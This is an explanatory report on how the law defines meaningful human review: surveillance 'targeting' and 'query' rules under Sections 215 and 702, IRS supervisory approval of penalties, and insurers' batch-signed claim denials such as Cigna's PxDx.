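The totals are so high because the Act allowed the government to go two steps out from each target. It could obtain the records of the target's phone and then those of every number that had been in contact with it, without suspecting the people who used those numbers. ODNI gives the example of a suspect whose phone leads to six others. If each linked pair of phones makes 500 calls, that is 3,000 calls. Each call produces a record on both sides, so the NSA receives 6,000 records from one target and seven phone numbers.

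The figures therefore overstate the number of calls and are a poor guide to the number of people. emptywheel's *I Con the Record Transparency Bingo 4* (2017) argued that the 2016 total was less intrusive than it sounded. A spokesman quoted in SC Magazine's *NSA collected 530 million calls and texts in 2017* said the jump in 2017 probably reflected yearly changes in the number of approved selection terms and how much data the companies kept. Outsiders could not check how many people the records covered. Congress had asked for a count of the distinct phone numbers and other identifiers, but the government said it had no technical way to produce one.

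Just Security's *The Intel Community’s Annual Transparency Report Raises More Questions Than It Answers* took the increase as a sign that the reform might not be working as Congress intended. The House Judiciary Committee (2015) described the bill as a ban on bulk collection, and by that measure the new definition did work. The government obtained 40 orders a year for about 40 targets, instead of ordering companies to hand over everything. But the Act did not limit how many records, or how many people's records, the government could collect for each target.

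Technical failures ended the programme before anyone tested the definition much further. In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had acquired under the Act since 2015, citing "technical irregularities" in data from the phone companies. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2020 that errors had kept recurring despite the agency's repairs, and that the programme had cost more than $100 million over three years. The NSA suspended it in early 2019 after weighing its intelligence value against the costs and the compliance problems. By the time the legal authority was due to expire on 15 March 2020, the agency had already decommissioned the equipment that received the records, according to *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein*.

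## "Targeting" and "query" under Section 702

Section 702 gave the NSA the contents of emails, texts and calls, whereas Section 215 gave it records of who had called whom. NSA analysts chose the targets. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) put the number of foreigners affected at hundreds of thousands a year.

A target did not have to be a suspect. Under the rules described in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), an analyst had to expect the target to possess, receive or send foreign intelligence on an approved subject. By 2026 the approved subjects were terrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade. The Ohio woman's cousin in Berlin might qualify because he worked in a foreign ministry. The analyst also had to write down the reasons for choosing a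 target, and the Justice Department later reviewed the choice.

### Who counted as a target

In Section 702, Congress barred the government from intentionally targeting anyone it knew to be in the United States, or an American anywhere. The government also could not intentionally acquire a message if it knew at the time that the sender and all the intended recipients were in the United States. It could not target a foreigner abroad if "the purpose" was to target a particular, known person inside the country, a practice called reverse targeting.

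None of these bans protected an American who wrote to a legitimate target. The Ohio woman's emails to her cousin counted as incidental collection, even if the analyst knew she wrote to him every day.

According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), all three federal appeals courts that considered incidental collection ruled that it was reasonable and needed no warrant. The Second Circuit reasoned that terrorists' messages to people in the United States are at least as important to monitor as their messages to each other abroad. That is a good argument when the target is a terrorist, but it is weaker when the target is a ministry official emailing a relative.

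The report, which the board's staff wrote and the board did not vote on, also found that the NSA followed its targeting rules at least 99.82% of the time from 2021 to 2024. Analysts almost always targeted foreigners they were allowed to target, but the figure does not measure how many Americans' messages the agency obtained in the process.

Reverse targeting was harder to detect because it depended on an analyst's motive. An analyst interested in both cousins could argue that the Ohio woman was not "the purpose". But an agency seldom needed that argument, because it could target her cousin for a sound reason and later search the stored messages for her name. Her privacy therefore depended mostly on the rules for searching.

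### Messages that mentioned a target

For years the NSA also collected messages that were neither to nor from a target. In "about" collection, its equipment scanned traffic on major internet cables for a target's identifier, such as an email address, anywhere in a message. If the Ohio woman emailed her cousin's address to a neighbour, and the message travelled over a route the NSA was monitoring for foreign traffic, the agency could collect it. The government considered the cousin the target, since the NSA wanted information about him. Section 702 did not define "target", so the text did not clearly rule this out.

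In May 2011 the government told the FISC that the equipment often could not separate one message from others travelling with it. For instance, a view of someone's inbox might arrive as a single unit, and if one email in it mentioned a target, the NSA collected every email in the view. In an opinion of 3 October 2011, Judge John Bates found that the agency was acquiring tens of thousands of wholly domestic messages a year.

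The government argued that it was not acquiring these messages intentionally. Bates disagreed, because the NSA knew what its equipment would pick up. But the statute banned the acquisition of a domestic message only if the NSA knew, when acquiring it, that the sender and all intended recipients were in the United States. The equipment could not determine this, so the NSA had not broken the ban, although Bates wrote that it had in practice "circumvented the spirit" of the provision. The word "intentionally" therefore gave Americans little protection in this case, and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon uses the same word.

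Bates did rule that the NSA's rules for keeping and using this material violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The NSA agreed to isolate the riskiest material, delete it sooner and stop searching its cable intercepts for Americans. In October 2016 the government disclosed that analysts had often run the forbidden searches. The NSA ended "about" collection the following spring.

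Congress first allowed the NSA to restart the practice if it gave notice, then banned it outright in 2024. Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report that the NSA has not resumed it. The ban covers any message that refers to a target but is neither to nor from one, so it applies regardless of what the NSA knew when it collected the message.

### What counted as a query

Congress first defined "query" in January 2018, when it renewed Section 702, as the use of one or more terms to retrieve raw communications "of or concerning United States persons" that the government had obtained under the section. Communications are raw, or "unminimized", until the agency removes the information about Americans that it may not keep or share. The definition covered the contents of messages and details such as addresses and times, and it did not require anyone to type the term into a search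 box.

The same law required agencies to record every term they used to search for an American. The FBI proposed to log all its searches without marking which ones concerned Americans, arguing that agents would lose time working out people's nationality. The FISC rejected the proposal in October 2018. Overseers could not have used such a log to find the searches they were supposed to check, even though it would have included all of them.

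The FISC also ruled that the FBI had to document why it was searching for an American. The government appealed. In 2019, the court of review upheld the ruling on records but did not decide whether the FBI's documentation of its reasons was adequate, according to the national security law site Lawfare. The FBI then changed its procedures on both points.

The 2018 law also contained a narrow warrant rule. An FBI agent who had searched Section 702 data for information about an American needed a FISC order before reading the contents, but only in a formally opened criminal investigation unrelated to national security. The rule also did not apply if the agent had designed the search to find foreign intelligence. The FBI never obtained such an order, although government reviews found several cases in which it should have. An agent could avoid the rule by searching before the formal investigation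 began or by saying the search was meant to find foreign intelligence.

The FBI searched Section 702 data for information about Americans on a large scale, and often improperly. *FISA Section 702* (2026), by the Brennan Center, a policy institute critical of the programme, lists baseless searches for protesters across the political spectrum, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The government's own overseers documented many of these cases.

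### The 2024 reform act

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The Act required FBI staff to write down, before searching for an American, the specific facts that made the search reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. A supervisor or lawyer had to approve the search in advance, unless it could help reduce a threat to someone's life or safety. The Justice Department had to audit every such search within 180 days. A "batch job", which runs many terms at once, needed a lawyer's approval.

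The act replaced the unused warrant rule with a ban on searches solely for evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for litigation, where prosecutors may have to find material that a defendant is entitled to see. From September to November 2024 the FBI ran 348 searches solely for evidence of a crime and opened the contents of messages in 62 of them. By 2026 it had reported no improper searches of this kind.

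All these duties applied only if there was a "query". An agent's search also had to meet a three-part standard: it had to be for foreign intelligence purposes, be based on specific facts suggesting it would find foreign intelligence, and avoid retrieving unnecessary material.

The statute defines "foreign intelligence" more narrowly for information about Americans than for information about foreigners. Information about a foreigner qualifies if it "relates to" the ability of the United States to protect itself from a listed threat, but information about an American must be "necessary" to that ability. In February 2025 the FISC found the procedures for a new programme on drug trafficking inadequate because they did not state the stricter test. The government argued that the procedures included the test by referring to the statute and that staff already knew the rule. The court still wanted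 it in writing, and the revised NSA and CIA procedures state it.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court also questioned an NSA practice that relied on two definitions of "foreign intelligence". Analysts could search Section 702 data with identifiers that the agency was already targeting under Executive Order 12333, without checking each search against Section 702's stricter standard. The government admitted that the order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than the statute does, but claimed that internal policies kept the two aligned in practice. In its March 2025 opinion, the court found this claim not fully supported and told the government to explain how the policies ensured that searches met the whole standard, and whether any of the identifiers could belong to Americans.

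### The FBI's filtering tool

The largest gap in the 2024 act came from a feature of an FBI computer system known as the "advanced filter function". An agent working on the cousin's case could have used it as follows:

1. The agent selected the cousin's account or the case file.
2. The system listed the "participants", the people who had communicated with him. A drop-down menu also showed how often each one appeared.
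3. The agent selected the Ohio woman's address.
4. The system retrieved her communications for the agent to read.

Filtering by her address was a query under the 2018 definition, because the address was a term that the system used to retrieve her communications. To the agent, it may have felt like sorting an inbox by sender, since the agent could already read the cousin's messages, including hers, and the filter saved scrolling through the rest. The Justice Department's National Security Division, which oversees the FBI's use of Section 702, also concluded that selecting a participant ran a query of the raw data and did not merely sort the results of an earlier one.

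According to the Brennan Center, the FBI did not count or track these searches, record its reasons for them or obtain the required approvals, and the Justice Department did not audit them. Overseers learned of the tool in August 2024, four months after the reform act passed. In September the FISC ordered the government to report on whether the tool involved querying. On 7 February 2025 the National Security Division answered that it did and directed the FBI to switch the tool off. A letter to the court dated 10 March discussed the shutdown.

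In its opinion of 18 March 2025, the FISC accepted this account and did not rule separately on the tool. The division could not check whether the searches had met the legal standard because it had no access to historical data, and it was still asking the FBI what records existed. The court approved the year's procedures, finding that on balance the agencies were likely to follow them. The FBI promised that if it turned the tool back on, it would tell the court and explain how it would comply with the query rules.

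The Brennan Center calls the episode a systemic violation of the act, which is stronger language than the court used. Still, if selecting a participant was a query, every unrecorded selection of an American broke the record-keeping rule, even if the agent had a good reason to look. It is unclear whether an FBI lawyer had decided that filtering was not a query or the people who built the software never asked, but the software did not handle it as one. Legislators who required a supervisor to approve searches for Americans surely meant to control tools that retrieve an American's messages by name or address.

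The same opinion mentions another FBI feature, standing alerts, that may have run queries unnoticed. The alerts automatically marked communications, and some of the markings could have caused the system to keep material past its deletion date. The FBI could not tell which markings came from the alerts. The court thought the effect on privacy was probably small, since the last active alert mostly marked messages that appeared to be empty.

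### What the compliance figures can show

The government has good evidence that the FBI's recorded searches improved. Justice Department reviewers checked 19,364 searches in 17 field divisions and found that 171, or 0.9%, failed the standard. The rate from comparable reviews was 4.2% in the court's April 2024 opinion and 1.1% that September. Rates varied between divisions, and in one, 46 of 396 searches failed. The new audits of searches that FBI staff had marked as involving Americans found 31 failures in 4,732.

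The Justice Department's Inspector General reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board quote the Inspector General's finding that the FBI appeared to be "no longer engaging in the widespread noncompliant querying" of a few years earlier. They add that the FBI's searches for Americans fell by about 87%, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. The staff credit the reforms but worry that paperwork, audit fatigue and fear of punishment now deter agents from running searches that could prevent an attack.

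Elizabeth Goitein, who works on surveillance law at the Brennan Center, has been one of the main critics of this evidence. Her organisation argues that the 2024 total is incomplete because it leaves out the filter searches, and that the reported rise in compliance can't be taken at face value because nobody audited those searches. The Inspector General's conclusion has the same weakness because it relied on oversight reports about searches the FBI had recorded.

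Goitein's side is right that the 0.9% error rate covers only the searches that reviewers saw. If agents also ran thousands of filter searches, the true rate could be much higher or even lower, and there is apparently no way to find out. The pressures that the board's staff describe would also have given agents a reason to prefer a filter that required no paperwork, although no public evidence shows that they used it to avoid paperwork.

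The improvement still matters despite this criticism. Auditors now check every search for an American that the FBI records, and they find that few break the rules. The FBI also has raw data from only about 3% of Section 702 targets, those connected to its formally opened national security investigations. The figures support the claim that agents follow the rules when the system notifies them that they are running a query, but not the broader claim that agents seldom look up Americans without a proper reason.

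### The March 2026 ruling

On 17 March 2026 the FISC approved the programme for another year but again objected to filtering tools. The opinion is classified, so the public knows it only through press reports and people who have read it. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) cited an anonymous source who said that the judge's concerns covered the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The Daily Caller News Foundation, relaying a New York Times report, said that under the ruling agencies may not use filters that refine search results to examine the communications of specific people who contact foreigners.

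The Brennan Center, also relying on press reports, says the FBI had been using a second, similar tool after it shut down the first, this time seemingly with the Justice Department's approval. If so, the totals for 2025 are incomplete too, including the 7,413 searches cited as evidence of reform. The FBI's 2025 promise to consult the court covered only the tool it had shut down, so it would not have applied to the second.

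The Justice Department appealed, according to The Western Journal, which also drew on the New York Times. Its arguments are secret, but it may be arguing that narrowing the results of a lawful search is not a new search. That argument would be more plausible for a tool that only sorts results. By late November the court of review had not published a decision. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who read the classified opinion in April, wrote that it raised "serious concerns" about the FBI. He had also read a letter from Senator Wyden describing a secret government interpretation of surveillance law, but Massie did not say what the interpretation was.

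The government missed both the senators' 15-day deadline for releasing the opinion and the statutory deadline. The USA FREEDOM Act requires the government to release significant opinions, now within 180 days, and that period expired on 13 September. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, found the opinion still secret almost two weeks later.

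In October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded that the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General explain the delay by 6 November and name the officials responsible. *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (VPNLab.io editorial team, 2026) summarises the letter, based on a WIRED report. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued for the opinion on 24 November.

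### After the lapse

Section 702 lapsed in June, but the surveillance has continued under the March order, which Sledge says can run until 17 March 2027. After that, according to the Congressional Research Service, the government will generally need an individual FISC order, based on probable cause, for each target. The cousin at the foreign ministry might still qualify as an agent of a foreign power, but many people who only receive useful information would not.

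The president might also try to fill the gap alone. In June two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted "if necessary" to authorise surveillance after the lapse. The statutory definition of "query" covers only material obtained under Section 702, so it would not apply to messages collected under such an order unless the president chose to include it in the order.

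Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds planned to renew Section 702 before the new Congress convenes by attaching it to the annual defence bill. Representative Himes expects next year's Congress to insist on "a very different 702". Of the bills introduced before the lapse, one would have extended the section unchanged, and another would have required a warrant for searches using Americans' names or identifiers.

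A warrant requirement may also come from the courts. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal district court held that searching Section 702 data for information about an American is a search under the Fourth Amendment and presumptively requires a warrant, even if the government collected the data lawfully. The case was on appeal when the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* appeared in March 2026. If Congress or the appeals court adopts this rule, agencies will have a stronger reason to classify a tool as something other than a query, because a query will need approval from a judge rather than a supervisor.

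By late November 2026 Congress had enacted neither a renewal nor a new definition of "query". Goitein told The American Prospect (2026) that the definition should cover any search aimed at finding or accessing information about an American, "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved". That definition would plainly cover the participants filter, whether the agent typed an address or picked it from a menu. It would be harder to apply to an agent who opened the cousin's messages for a legitimate reason and then scrolled through them looking for the Ohio woman, because software can log a selected address but not what the agent hoped to find.

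## Supervisors' approval of US tax penalties

When an FBI agent reads someone's messages in a search that no supervisor approved, that person rarely finds out. People who receive a tax penalty know about it, have money at stake and can ask a court whether a supervisor approved it. Their lawsuits have forced judges to decide, in public and after hearing both sides, what it means for an official to approve something.

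Section 6751(b) of the U.S. tax code (*Procedural requirements*), which Congress enacted in 1998, bars the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from assessing a penalty unless the "initial determination" is "personally approved (in writing)". This approval must come from the immediate supervisor of the official who made the determination, or from a higher official whom the Treasury designates. The rule exempts some routine penalties, such as those for late filing, and any penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means".

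Congress wanted to stop IRS agents from using penalties to pressure taxpayers into settling. An agent who finds that someone underpaid by $50,000 can often add a 20% penalty, or $10,000. The agent could then offer to drop the penalty, even if it was never justified, in return for the taxpayer accepting the rest of the bill. A tax lawyer speaking for the American Bar Association told a Senate committee in 1998 that the IRS would often threaten penalties against people who did not settle. The committee wrote that penalties should "only be imposed where appropriate and not as a bargaining chip".

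The wording suited this purpose badly. After an audit, the agent typically sends a "30-day letter", which proposes the extra tax and any penalty and offers an appeal inside the IRS. If the dispute continues, the IRS issues a notice of deficiency, which gives the taxpayer 90 days to petition the Tax Court for a hearing before paying. Assessment comes last, when the IRS formally records the debt. Section 6751(b) requires only that approval come before assessment, but the bargaining it was meant to prevent happens much earlier. In *Clarify That Supervisory Approval Is Required Under IRC § 6751(b)* (2024), the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the IRS that speaks for taxpayers, blames the confusion on "an apparent drafting error".

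### How the courts gave the rule force

For nearly 20 years, few taxpayers used the rule as a defence, according to The Tax Adviser's *Penalty defenses and the supervisory-approval requirement* (2020). In November 2016 the U.S. Tax Court nearly made it useless. Nine of the 17 judges in *Graev v. Commissioner* held that a supervisor could approve a penalty at any time before assessment, and that a taxpayer could not raise the issue until the penalty was assessed. A supervisor could therefore sign after the court had upheld the penalty. Five dissenting judges wrote that a signature at that stage "would add nothing to the process".

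In *Chai v. Commissioner* (2017), the Second Circuit sided with the *Graev* dissenters. Chai, an architect, had not reported a $2 million payment for signing tax shelter papers. He first pointed out the missing approval after his trial. The IRS argued that he had raised it too late and then, after *Graev*, that he had raised it too early. It never claimed that a supervisor had approved the penalty.

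The judges reasoned that approval matters only while the supervisor can still refuse it. Once a Tax Court decision is final, the IRS must assess whatever the court has upheld. So the judges set the deadline for approval at the notice of deficiency, or at the court filing in which the IRS first asks for the penalty. They also required the government to prove approval as part of its case. Chai still owed the tax, but the court cancelled the penalty.

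The majority in *Graev* thought that a court's review of a penalty would expose any abuse. The Second Circuit responded that when taxpayers give in to the threat of a penalty, they settle, and the Tax Court never reviews the case.

The Tax Court overruled part of its *Graev* decision later in 2017 and then went further than the Second Circuit. TaxConnections' *Section 6751(b) And Assessable Penalties* describes the court's 2019 ruling in *Clay*, which required approval before the IRS formally told the taxpayer of its decision to penalise. The court applied this rule strictly in *Belair Woods* (2020), a dispute over a charitable deduction. Tax Notes' *Penalty Approval Not Required Before Proposed Adjustments Letter* reports that a supervisor had approved three penalties on a form, and that the IRS added a fourth to its final notice without approval. The court rejected only the fourth. In *Oropeza*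 (also 2020), the supervisor approved the penalties only after the IRS had sent its letter and audit report. Judge Lauber's opinion, in *Tax Court Holds IRS Supervisory Penalty Approval Was Untimely*, rejected them all, along with an attempt to double the rate to 40%.

### How late the signature may come

Appeals courts outside New York have since allowed later signatures because the section sets no express deadline before assessment and, in their view, judges should not add one. The Treasury took a similar view in the IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), the first regulations under the section, which took effect on 23 December 2024.

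| Source of the deadline | Latest time for approval |
|---|---|
| Tax Court, where no appeals court has ruled otherwise | Before the IRS formally tells the taxpayer it has decided to penalise |
| Second Circuit | By the notice of deficiency, or the court filing that first asks for the penalty |
| Treasury regulations | The same, but any time before assessment if the taxpayer cannot go to the Tax Court first |
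| Fifth and Ninth Circuits | Before assessment or, if earlier, before the supervisor loses the power to refuse |
| Eleventh Circuit | Before assessment |

The Treasury maintains that the appeals courts agree, and in many cases their rules lead to the same result, because a supervisor normally loses the power to refuse approval when the notice of deficiency goes out. The appeals courts differ more from the Tax Court than from each other. The Tax Court follows the appeals court that would hear the taxpayer's appeal, so the same late signature can invalidate a penalty in one state but not in another.

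The Fifth Circuit ruled against Bernard Swift, a Texas doctor, in July 2025. It held that the IRS could obtain a supervisor's approval after sending him and his wife a letter indicating that they owed penalties, according to Parker Tax Publishing's *Fifth Circuit Nixes Microcaptive Insurance Arrangements That Lacked Risk Distribution* (2025). The Swifts asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement, but it declined on 20 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Passes on Case Challenging IRS Penalty Approval* (2026).

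In one of the regulations' examples, an agent sends a taxpayer a report that includes a penalty, and the taxpayer agrees to it and signs. The supervisor then approves the penalty. The IRS has complied because the approval came before assessment. This late deadline permits something very close to the situation the Senate committee described, since the agent could have used an unapproved penalty to obtain the agreement.

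The Treasury replies that no court has ever found an IRS employee using a penalty as a bargaining chip, that no commenter on the draft rules identified a specific case, and that an earlier deadline would not prevent bargaining anyway. It also objects that missed formalities let people escape penalties they deserve. That objection is fair, and Chai's case may be an example. The lack of court findings is weaker evidence because, as the Second Circuit explained, threats that work do not reach a judge. An approval given after the taxpayer has signed cannot discourage the threat, so the regulations leave a loophole.

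### What counts as approval

No court has required the supervisor to study the case. In *Belair Woods*, the Tax Court declined to make the IRS show the "depth or comprehensiveness" of a supervisor's review. Judges have also refused to let taxpayers cross-examine agents and supervisors about the review, calling such questions irrelevant when a written approval exists.

A large company tested this position in the U.S. Tax Court in *Computer Sciences Corporation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025). The IRS had rejected a $651.2 million capital loss and added a penalty of about $45.6 million. The agent's supervisor, Richard Guastello, had approved the penalty four times in two months, first on the day he received the draft. The company argued that his signatures were not a "meaningful review" because a worksheet he signed had directed the agent to skip the question of whether the company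 had a reasonable basis for its tax position.

The court ruled for the IRS. It reasoned that "approve" can mean simply giving official sanction, which a signature does. The supervisor had to sign while still able to refuse, but the section did not require any particular amount of time or effort, so a few seconds spent on the form would be enough.

Guastello had probably done more than that. He had met the company's representatives and taken notes on their argument. The worksheet did not address the question because a Treasury regulation required a disclosure form that the company had not filed. The court found that even if the law had required reasoned decision-making, he would have met that standard.

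The court has practical reasons for not examining how thoroughly a supervisor reviewed a penalty. If the depth of review mattered, every penalty case could turn into a trial about what a manager was thinking years earlier. The Tax Court also decides for itself whether the penalty is correct, so a taxpayer who litigates gets a new review from a judge. For people who pay or settle without that review, the supervisor may be the only check outside the audit.

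### The backdated form

A signature is useful evidence only if its date is correct. In the LakePoint case, a partnership claimed a $38 million deduction for giving up development rights on land. The IRS told the Tax Court in August 2022 that the supervisor, Catherine Brooks, had signed the penalty form on 16 July 2016, and supplied her sworn declaration. The court accepted that date and ruled for the IRS in March 2023.

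Brooks had actually signed the form on 10 February 2017, after IRS lawyers recommended adding penalties to it, and had written in the July date. She warned the agency's lawyers in November 2022 that the date might be wrong. They still gave the court the July date in a filing that December, and told it the truth only in April 2023. Judge Weiler (2023), in *LakePoint Land II LLC et al. v. Commissioner*, withdrew the earlier ruling and found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. He granted the partnership's request for sanctions in part, but left the government's liability for the extra legal costs to be decided after trial. He also declined to rule the approval invalid as a sanction against the IRS.

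The IRS may not have needed the false date. Under the Eleventh Circuit's rule, which governed the case, a signature in February 2017 would have been early enough, because the IRS did not issue its final notice until 27 March. Within weeks of Weiler's ruling, the agency gave up the whole $15.2 million penalty, according to Bloomberg Law's *IRS Backdating Case Nears an End* (2023). The false date was discovered because LakePoint had enough at stake to demand the IRS's emails, which a person facing a $2,000 penalty would be much less likely to do.

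### The Treasury's definitions

The 2024 regulations define the section's other key terms loosely. "Personally approved (in writing)" covers any writing meant to show assent and requires no signature or particular words. Commenters had asked for digital signatures with automatic timestamps, which would have made backdating harder. The Treasury called these a possible best practice but refused to mandate them because the section requires only writing.

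An "immediate supervisor" is anyone responsible for reviewing another person's penalty proposals without an intermediary. A "higher level official" is anyone whose job duties or the IRS manual direct them to approve such proposals. The House Ways and Means Committee's *HR 5346 One Pager* (2025) says agents can "shop around for sympathetic supervisors" and get approval from "virtually any other employee". This is an overstatement, because the approver's job must include reviewing or approving penalty proposals. The Treasury looks at duties instead of titles because audit staff often report to different managers for different parts of a case. But its definition does give some agents a choice of approver. In one of the Treasury's examples, either the manager for a single issue or the manager of the whole audit can approve the same penalty.

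The regulations also treat a penalty as new if a different official proposes it independently. If a supervisor rejects an agent's proposal because the evidence is weak and the taxpayer later goes to court, an IRS lawyer can propose the same penalty, and the lawyer's own supervisor can approve it. The first supervisor's refusal therefore doesn't prevent the penalty, although two people have still judged it justified, as Congress intended, and the lawyer may have had better evidence.

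### Penalties set by computer

The IRS argued that Chai's penalty fell under the exception for automated penalties because it was a mechanical computation, although the agency did not claim that a computer had made it. The Second Circuit rejected the argument after reviewing the paperwork, which showed that an employee had decided Chai had no reasonable excuse.

In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the Tax Court held that the exception applied to a penalty that software had determined without a human examiner. Perversely, a penalty needs a supervisor's approval if an agent considered whether the taxpayer deserved it, but not if software imposed it without anyone considering that question. The IRS can therefore avoid the approval rule by removing the examiner as well as the supervisor.

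The 2024 regulations adopt this reading. A penalty is "automatically calculated" if an IRS program generates the notice that proposes it, but it loses that status if the taxpayer challenges the penalty or the underlying tax and an employee considers the challenge. In the Treasury's example, a program finds that a tax return omits income reported by a bank or employer, and mails a notice proposing more tax and a penalty. The taxpayer writes back asking only for more time and does not write again. The program then issues a notice of deficiency, and no supervisor has to approve the penalty.

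One commenter also objected that the IRS could keep a penalty exempt by ignoring the taxpayer's letter, because the exception ends only when an employee considers the response. The Treasury answered that IRS policy already requires full and fair consideration of such letters, and that how the agency handles its mail was outside the scope of the rules. It added that even if the IRS did ignore a letter, no individual would have made the decision, so there would be no supervisor to approve it.

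Congress wrote the exception, and it has some logic. A program does not bargain with taxpayers, and the penalty in the Treasury's example is mostly arithmetic. For an individual, it generally applies when the shortfall exceeds the larger of $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax. But Congress used the word "calculated", which describes working out the amount of a penalty. A program that also selects the taxpayer and proposes the penalty does the part of the agent's job that the supervisor was supposed to check. The Senate committee wanted penalties only "where appropriate", and deciding whether someone had a good excuse for a mistake takes more than arithmetic.

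### What cancellation enforces

The approval rule is much harder to ignore than the surveillance rules because a penalty is cancelled if the supervisor's approval is missing or late, even if the taxpayer deserved the penalty. The taxpayer does not have to prove that the supervisor would have refused or that the agent acted in bad faith. When the taxpayer is an individual, the IRS must produce the approval as part of its case, while a corporation has to raise the issue itself. The IRS therefore has good reason to get the signature on time and keep a copy.

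The remedy works this well because a judge can usually check a signature and a date from the file. Nobody can check a supervisor's attention in the same way, and the courts have not tried. The IRS therefore loses a penalty if the supervisor signs even a day late and keeps it if the supervisor signs on time, regardless of how carefully the supervisor reviewed it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Fair and Accountable IRS Reviews Act* (2025), which the House passed by voice vote on 1 December 2025, would strengthen the part of the approval rule that already works. It would require approval before the IRS sends the taxpayer anything in writing about the penalty, so an agent could no longer bargain in writing with an unapproved penalty. It would also define the immediate supervisor as the person to whom the official reports. The bill would keep the exception for automated penalties and would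 not require the supervisor to read the file. The Senate referred it to its Finance Committee the next day, the latest action listed in wtfvote.us' *Fair and Accountable IRS Reviews Act*.

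## What counts as a "review" in insurance denials and military targeting

US tax judges check that a supervisor signed a penalty in time, but not how closely the supervisor looked at it. Many US states ask more of health insurers. Before an insurer denies a claim as medically unnecessary, one of its own doctors, known as a medical director, must review it. Regulators told ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, that they expect the medical director to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use medical expertise. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

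### Cigna's batches

Cigna kept a list, known as PxDx for "procedure-to-diagnosis", of the conditions for which it would pay for certain tests and treatments. A claim went through the system as follows:

1. Software compared the treatment on the claim with the patient's diagnosis.
2. If the two matched, Cigna could pay automatically.
3. If they did not match, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director.
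4. The medical director signed a batch of denials electronically, without opening the patients' files.
5. Each patient received a letter with the doctor's signature.

"It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these letters about a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, although the test had confirmed it. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

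The speed of the process also changed which claims Cigna denied. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying small claims without checking them had been cheaper. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Cigna estimated in an internal presentation that this would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test. In another document, the company estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

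Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped create PxDx, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims, that the list picked out claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that checking each one by hand would be an "administrative hassle". Cigna's *Motion to Dismiss the Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) calls the ProPublica article misleading but relies on Muney's explanation in it.

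The evidence about the process is good because it comes from internal documents, former employees and a named executive who defended the system, but it does not show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plans could not reasonably be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

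The patients also relied on a California law that allows only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd found that they had adequately alleged a violation. He reasoned that if doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, they could not even oversee the algorithm. He also ruled that federal law on employee benefits did not override the California requirement, because that requirement regulates insurance.

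Drozd's order answers the question of what counts as a review more directly than any of the tax rulings, but it is preliminary, made at a stage when a judge has to assume that the patients' allegations are true. Drozd also dismissed a large part of the case. Cigna had produced evidence that PxDx was not used on the claims of three of the six patients, and those three had offered nothing to contradict it. None of the six had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The rest of the lawsuit therefore challenges how Cigna reviewed insurance claims, not whether it owed the money. An August 2026 *Joint Stipulation* lists two remaining plaintiffs. The two sides were due to finish arguing in February 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action, and were asking for more time.

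The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes a lawsuit over insurance coverage for care after a hospital stay, such as time in a nursing home. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program called nH Predict to deny coverage in breach of their insurance agreements. Optum, UnitedHealth's health services arm, says the tool does not make coverage determinations.

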